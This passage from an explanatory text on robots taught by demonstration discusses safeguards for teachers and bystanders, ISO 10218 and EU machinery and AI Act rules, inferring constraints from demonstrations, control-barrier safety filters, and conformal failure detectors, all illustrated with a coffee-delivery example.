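
Evidence that repairs carry over to new conditions is limited. CR-DAgger succeeded in all its book trials, including some with books that were not in the training data, so its corrections did transfer to similar objects. ReDex used the same simulated policy for every object in a task, but trained a separate repaired policy for each object with new corrections. Li and colleagues didn't report trying the block's policy on the phone, and they warn that learning from so few real runs may make the repaired policy more sensitive to new conditions.

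Neither experiment included a moved obstacle or a new instruction. If someone using CR-DAgger pushed the coffee away from the laptop, the network would learn to add a sideways movement when the camera images resembled those recorded during the push. With the laptop on the other side of the desk, it might add nothing or push the cup the wrong way. A robot that had used the same push to change how much weight it gives to closeness to the laptop could plan a new path.

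## How people are kept safe when the lesson no longer fits

A correction that moves a cup of hot coffee the wrong way could scald someone as well as ruin a laptop. An arm taught by hand can endanger people in three ways. It can injure the teacher during the lesson. It can replay an unsafe demonstration, like the about 4% that Vanc and colleagues thought could damage their equipment. It can also repeat a good lesson in a scene the lesson didn't cover, such as when a child is sitting at a desk that used to be empty.

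No single safeguard covers every case. A switch in the teacher's hand protects the teacher during the lesson but does nothing afterward. A speed limit makes a bad motion gentler but does not correct it.

### Protecting the person who guides the arm

A person who guides an arm by hand stands within its reach while its motors are powered. The arm can trap fingers between its links or against the desk. If someone has entered the wrong weight for the load, the arm can sink when the teacher expects it to hold its position. It can also lurch when the controller switches between following its own plan and following the teacher's hand.

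The usual protection is an enabling device, a switch that a person has to hold for the arm to move. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), Part 2 of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218, refers to a separate standard for switches with three positions. With these switches, the arm can move only while the switch is half pressed. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the arm, because a frightened person may do either.

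Speed limits give the person time to react. The traditional limit for industrial robots under manual control is 250 millimetres per second. An arm that needs 0.2 seconds to stop from that speed travels at most 5 centimetres, which is still enough to trap a finger.

In PAKT, the teacher holds down a button to pause the policy and put the arm in guiding mode. The software then resets its target to the arm's measured position and zero speed, so the arm doesn't jump towards an old target. Johannsmeier and Narang note that this reduces any jump but doesn't guarantee a maximum force. The button only selects who is in control, so it can't replace a switch that stops the arm.

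In CR-DAgger, the policy keeps running while a person pushes against the arm to correct it. Pausing the arm first seems safer when it is holding something hot.

### Limits on distance, speed and force

After the lesson, the arm may work near people without anyone holding a switch. Engineers can then use speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors track people and the arm slows or stops before anyone can reach it. In simplified form, the distance it needs is

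S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s + m.

Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r is the arm's speed, t_r is the system's reaction time, t_s is the arm's stopping time, d_s is its braking distance, and m is a margin for measurement errors. Suppose a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second and the arm moves at 0.5. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a stopping time of 0.3 seconds and a margin of 20 centimetres, the distance comes to about 97 centimetres. Someone sitting at the desk would nearly always be closer than that, so the arm would rarely deliver the coffee.

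The alternative is power and force limiting, which allows contact but keeps it below a threshold. Engineers distinguish between transient contact, where the person's body can recoil, and quasi-static contact, where the arm traps it against something. A simple model of transient contact treats the body as a spring:

F = v√(μk),

where F is the peak force, v is the speed at contact, μ is the effective mass of the arm and body part together, and k is the body's stiffness. With invented values of 4 kilograms and 40,000 newtons per metre, contact at 0.25 metres per second produces a peak of 100 newtons, and contact at 0.5 produces 200.

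In this example the force peaks about 16 milliseconds after contact, before most arms can brake, so the arm has to be moving slowly before it touches anyone. If it traps a hand against the desk, the motors' force matters more than the speed, and an arm that stops but keeps pressing can still cause injury.

### What ISO 10218 covers

Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the "robot application", which includes the tool, the workpieces, the task program and the surrounding machinery. Until 2025, much of the guidance on people and robots sharing a space was in a separate 2016 document, ISO/TS 15066. According to ISO, most of that document's requirements are now in Part 2. The Robot Report notes that Part 1 now includes requirements for robots designed to share a space with people.

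IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, lists three types of collaboration in the new Part 2: hand-guided control, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. The annex on separation distances is normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard must comply with it. The annex on contact limits is only informative, but the main text also has a section on power and force limiting, so a company can't ignore contact forces.

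ISO/TS 15066 required a hand-guided robot to be at a monitored standstill before the person entered its workspace. The person then moved it using a guiding device near the end-effector with an enabling switch, while the controller monitored the speed. These rules suit an operator who steers a robot as part of the job, for example to fit a heavy car part. The 2025 standard has a section on hand-guided control and also requires safeguards for people programming a robot.

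ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be collaborative. The application includes the task program and the workpiece, so teaching a robot a new motion or giving it a new object changes what the company has to assess. For example, a company that has only checked an arm with empty plastic cups still has to check it with hot coffee.

The standard is voluntary and covers only workplaces where public access is restricted or prohibited and the people present are working adults. It excludes household products, healthcare and aids for people with physical impairments. Many of the robots that researchers hope to teach by hand would fall under these exclusions.

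### Why limiting force is not enough

Limiting a robot arm's power and force does not by itself make it safe, because even a weak arm can carry a dangerous object. ISO contrasts carrying a small, hot metal bolt with carrying a large box of paper tissues. IBF Solutions reports that the new Part 1 does put very weak robots in a separate class, with reduced requirements for their control systems.

An arm carrying hot coffee can scald someone without touching them, and even a protective stop can cause a spill. Stopping from half a metre per second in 0.3 seconds would tilt the coffee's surface by about 10 degrees, and stopping in 0.1 seconds would tilt it by about 27 degrees, not counting any sloshing. A faster stop therefore reduces the risk of a collision but makes a spill more likely. A lid or a cooler drink would reduce the risk of scalding, but a lower force threshold would not.

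With a blade, the contact area matters more than the force. A push of 20 newtons spread over 4 square centimetres of skin gives a pressure of 5 newtons per square centimetre. The same push through an edge 2 centimetres long and a tenth of a millimetre wide gives 1,000 newtons per square centimetre, and a sharp knife has a much thinner edge than that. A cover over the blade would protect people better than any force limit that still let the robot cut.

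Force is the right thing to limit around a fragile patient, but the usual threshold was set for working adults. It may be too high for someone with brittle bones or thin skin, or someone who can't pull away. A force limit would still have caught the simulated scratching robot that pressed far too hard on a patient's arm. Force limits help protect against crushing and hard impacts, but they don't prove that the whole task is safe.

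### European rules for robots that learn

The EU's Machinery Regulation has separate requirements on sharp edges, extreme temperatures and objects that a machine might drop. It also covers control systems with "self-evolving behaviour". Such a system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. A robot could therefore learn a new route for the coffee, but it could not learn to raise the safety limit on its own speed.

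The regulation has not yet taken effect, and in July 2026 the EU changed how it relates to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. As of early December 2026, the main dates are:

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amending law takes effect and removes machinery from the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk requirements |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 |
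| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk requirements begin for a list of sensitive uses |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk requirements begin for AI in other regulated products, and equivalent requirements for machinery must apply by this date |

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect. The amending law, also on EUR-Lex, requires the European Commission to write the AI requirements relevant to machinery into the Machinery Regulation. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational safety in Europe, explains that this is meant to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. It adds that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

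Many robots taught by demonstration may fall outside the high-risk rules. A UK government memorandum in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) sets out two conditions for the rules to apply. The AI must be a safety component, meaning it protects people or property or could endanger them if it fails. The machine must also be of a type that requires outside assessment, although some manufacturers can avoid that assessment by following approved standards. The UK government expects few machines to meet both conditions at present.

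A policy that could spill hot coffee on someone might meet the first condition, but ordinary robot arms are not on the regulation's list of machines that need outside assessment. The list does include machines in which a self-evolving, machine-learning system performs a safety function. An arm that relies on a learning vision system to stop for people would therefore probably fall under the high-risk rules, but probably not one that learns its route and relies on a conventional scanner to stop. The meaning of "self-evolving" is open to dispute. *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, from the certification company Intertek, argues that the term may include models that finished training before sale, if they adapt their behaviour during operation.

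Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, argue that the change leaves workers' protection uncertain until 2028. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person and leaves no record to show the driver why. Manufacturers can follow AI Act standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani object that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

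Their concern about delay is only partly convincing, because AI in other regulated products also has until August 2028 to comply. If the Commission meets its deadline, machinery will have to comply no later than that. Their concern about records is more convincing. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require self-evolving machines to keep data on their safety decisions for a year, but only so that the manufacturer can prove compliance to a national authority, and the forklift driver will have no right under this rule to see the data.

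### Inferring what the teacher avoided

Somebody has to define the movement space that a robot must stay within. Demonstrations are a poor way to do this, because they show what the teacher did but not what the teacher would have forbidden. If the cup never passes over the keyboard in ten demonstrations, that path may be forbidden, or the teacher may have had no reason to use it.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, get more information from the better paths that the teacher didn't take. They assume that the teacher minimises a known quantity, such as path length, while obeying a constraint that the robot doesn't know. The software generates paths that the arm could have followed with a lower value of that quantity. Each of these paths must break the constraint somewhere, since otherwise the teacher would have chosen a better path.

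Suppose the desk is divided into squares. The shortest path to the coaster crosses squares P, Q and R, but the teacher goes from P around Q to R. The demonstration shows that P and R are allowed, so Q must be forbidden. If the shortest path had crossed two squares that the teacher avoided, the robot could infer only that at least one was forbidden. Another demonstration that passed through one of them would show that the other was forbidden.

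In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Scobee and Sastry use probabilities instead. They start from the maximum-entropy model and remove the paths that a proposed constraint would forbid:

P(path | constraint) = exp(β × reward) / Z_allowed.

Z_allowed is the sum of exp(β × reward) over the remaining paths only. The software looks for the constraint that makes the demonstrations most likely, adds it, and repeats until another constraint would make little difference.

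In the earlier coffee example, with β at 5, a teacher who only wanted a short path would take the moderate detour with probability 0.12. Forbidding the area under the straight path raises this to 0.95. Forbidding the area under the wide detour hardly changes it, because the teacher was already unlikely to go that way. One demonstration therefore favours a ban on the straight path by about 8 to 1, and three demonstrations favour it by about 520 to 1.

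But those numbers would be the same if the teacher had avoided the straight path for an incidental reason, such as a shopping bag on the desk that day or a chair that the arm's elbow would have bumped. The robot would then avoid a harmless area, and more demonstrations from the same chair would make it more certain that the area was off limits. It would make a similar mistake if the teacher wanted a smooth path and the software assumed that they wanted a short one.

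The opposite error, missing a real constraint, is more dangerous. If a tablet lies beyond the detour, no path more efficient than the demonstrated one crosses it, so the demonstrations give no evidence that the robot should avoid it. A careless demonstration that clips the corner of the laptop would even mark that corner as allowed. Inferred constraints are useful as suggestions for a person to check, but a weak basis for deciding where a robot may safely go.

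### Filtering the robot's commands

Once someone has defined a safe set, a filter can keep the robot inside it whatever the policy wants to do. The filter checks each command and, if necessary, replaces it with the closest one that is safe. A common version uses a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter chooses the command u that minimises

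‖u − u_policy‖², subject to ḣ ≥ −αh.

Here ḣ is how fast h would change under the new command, and α sets how quickly the robot may approach the edge. Suppose the cup must stay at least 10 centimetres from the laptop, so h is the distance minus 10, and α is 2 per second. At a distance of 30 centimetres, the cup may approach at up to 40 centimetres per second. At 15 centimetres, it may approach at up to 10 centimetres per second, and at 10 centimetres it may not come any closer. If the policy commands an approach speed of 20 centimetres per second at a distance of 15 centimetres, the filter halves that speed and does not change any sideways movement.

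Unlike the convergence proofs for movement primitives, this guarantee covers the route as well as the destination. It holds only if the arm follows the filtered commands and the robot has the laptop's position right. If the camera misplaces the laptop by 5 centimetres, the real gap could shrink to 5 centimetres. The filter also doesn't protect objects that nobody specified, such as a tablet, and it enforces mistaken bans as strictly as correct ones.

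A filter can also get the robot stuck. If the policy keeps steering the cup straight at the laptop, the filter may stop the cup in front of it, and the cup will never reach the coaster. Two safety conditions can also conflict, for instance when a person reaches across the desk and the arm can't stop in time without spilling the coffee. An engineer has to decide beforehand which condition takes priority.

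### Detecting failure and asking for help

Unlike a filter, which needs a definition of what is unsafe, a failure detector looks for signs that the robot is failing, then stops it or calls a person. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector on successful runs that raises an alarm when the policy's inputs and outputs look too unusual. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) uses successes and failures to train a detector that reads the internal signals of a vision-language-action model, and tests it on tasks not in the training data.

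Detectors can raise false alarms or miss failures, and a stricter threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 deliveries and 20 of them go wrong. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 25% missed-failure rate would interrupt 49 good deliveries, catch 15 bad ones and miss five. Fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be real, so the person who answers them might soon stop taking them seriously.

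Both detectors use conformal prediction to set their thresholds. In a simple version, the developer records 19 successful runs, notes the highest warning score in each, and sets the threshold at the largest of these 19 scores. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold and causing a false alarm. In general, with n runs and an allowed false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉th lowest score.

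The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the developer might have recorded. If the scores are continuous, a particular set has about a 14% chance of producing a threshold with a false-alarm rate above 10%. The guarantee also doesn't limit missed failures, since a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. A developer could limit them by calibrating on failed runs, but only for future failures that resemble the recorded ones.

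The guarantee no longer holds if conditions change, which is when a detector matters most. New lighting could set off an alarm on every run. If someone moves the laptop, the scene may still look familiar enough to keep the score low while the cup passes over the keyboard. The calibration runs can also be misleading if the developer counted every cup that reached the coaster as a success.

Some robots ask a question before they act. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), by Ren, Dixit and colleagues, a language model proposes several next steps, and conformal prediction is used to discard the unlikely ones. If more than one remains, the robot asks a person to choose. A robot told to put the coffee "on the mat" could ask which of two mats the person means. Conformal prediction's statistical guarantee requires that new situations resemble the ones used for calibration.

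A robot that detects a problem partway through a task also needs a safe way to respond. Stopping works well if the robot is holding a cup level above an empty part of the desk. If the cup is tilting over someone's lap, the robot has to level it and move it away before stopping, and an engineer must design and test that response in advance.
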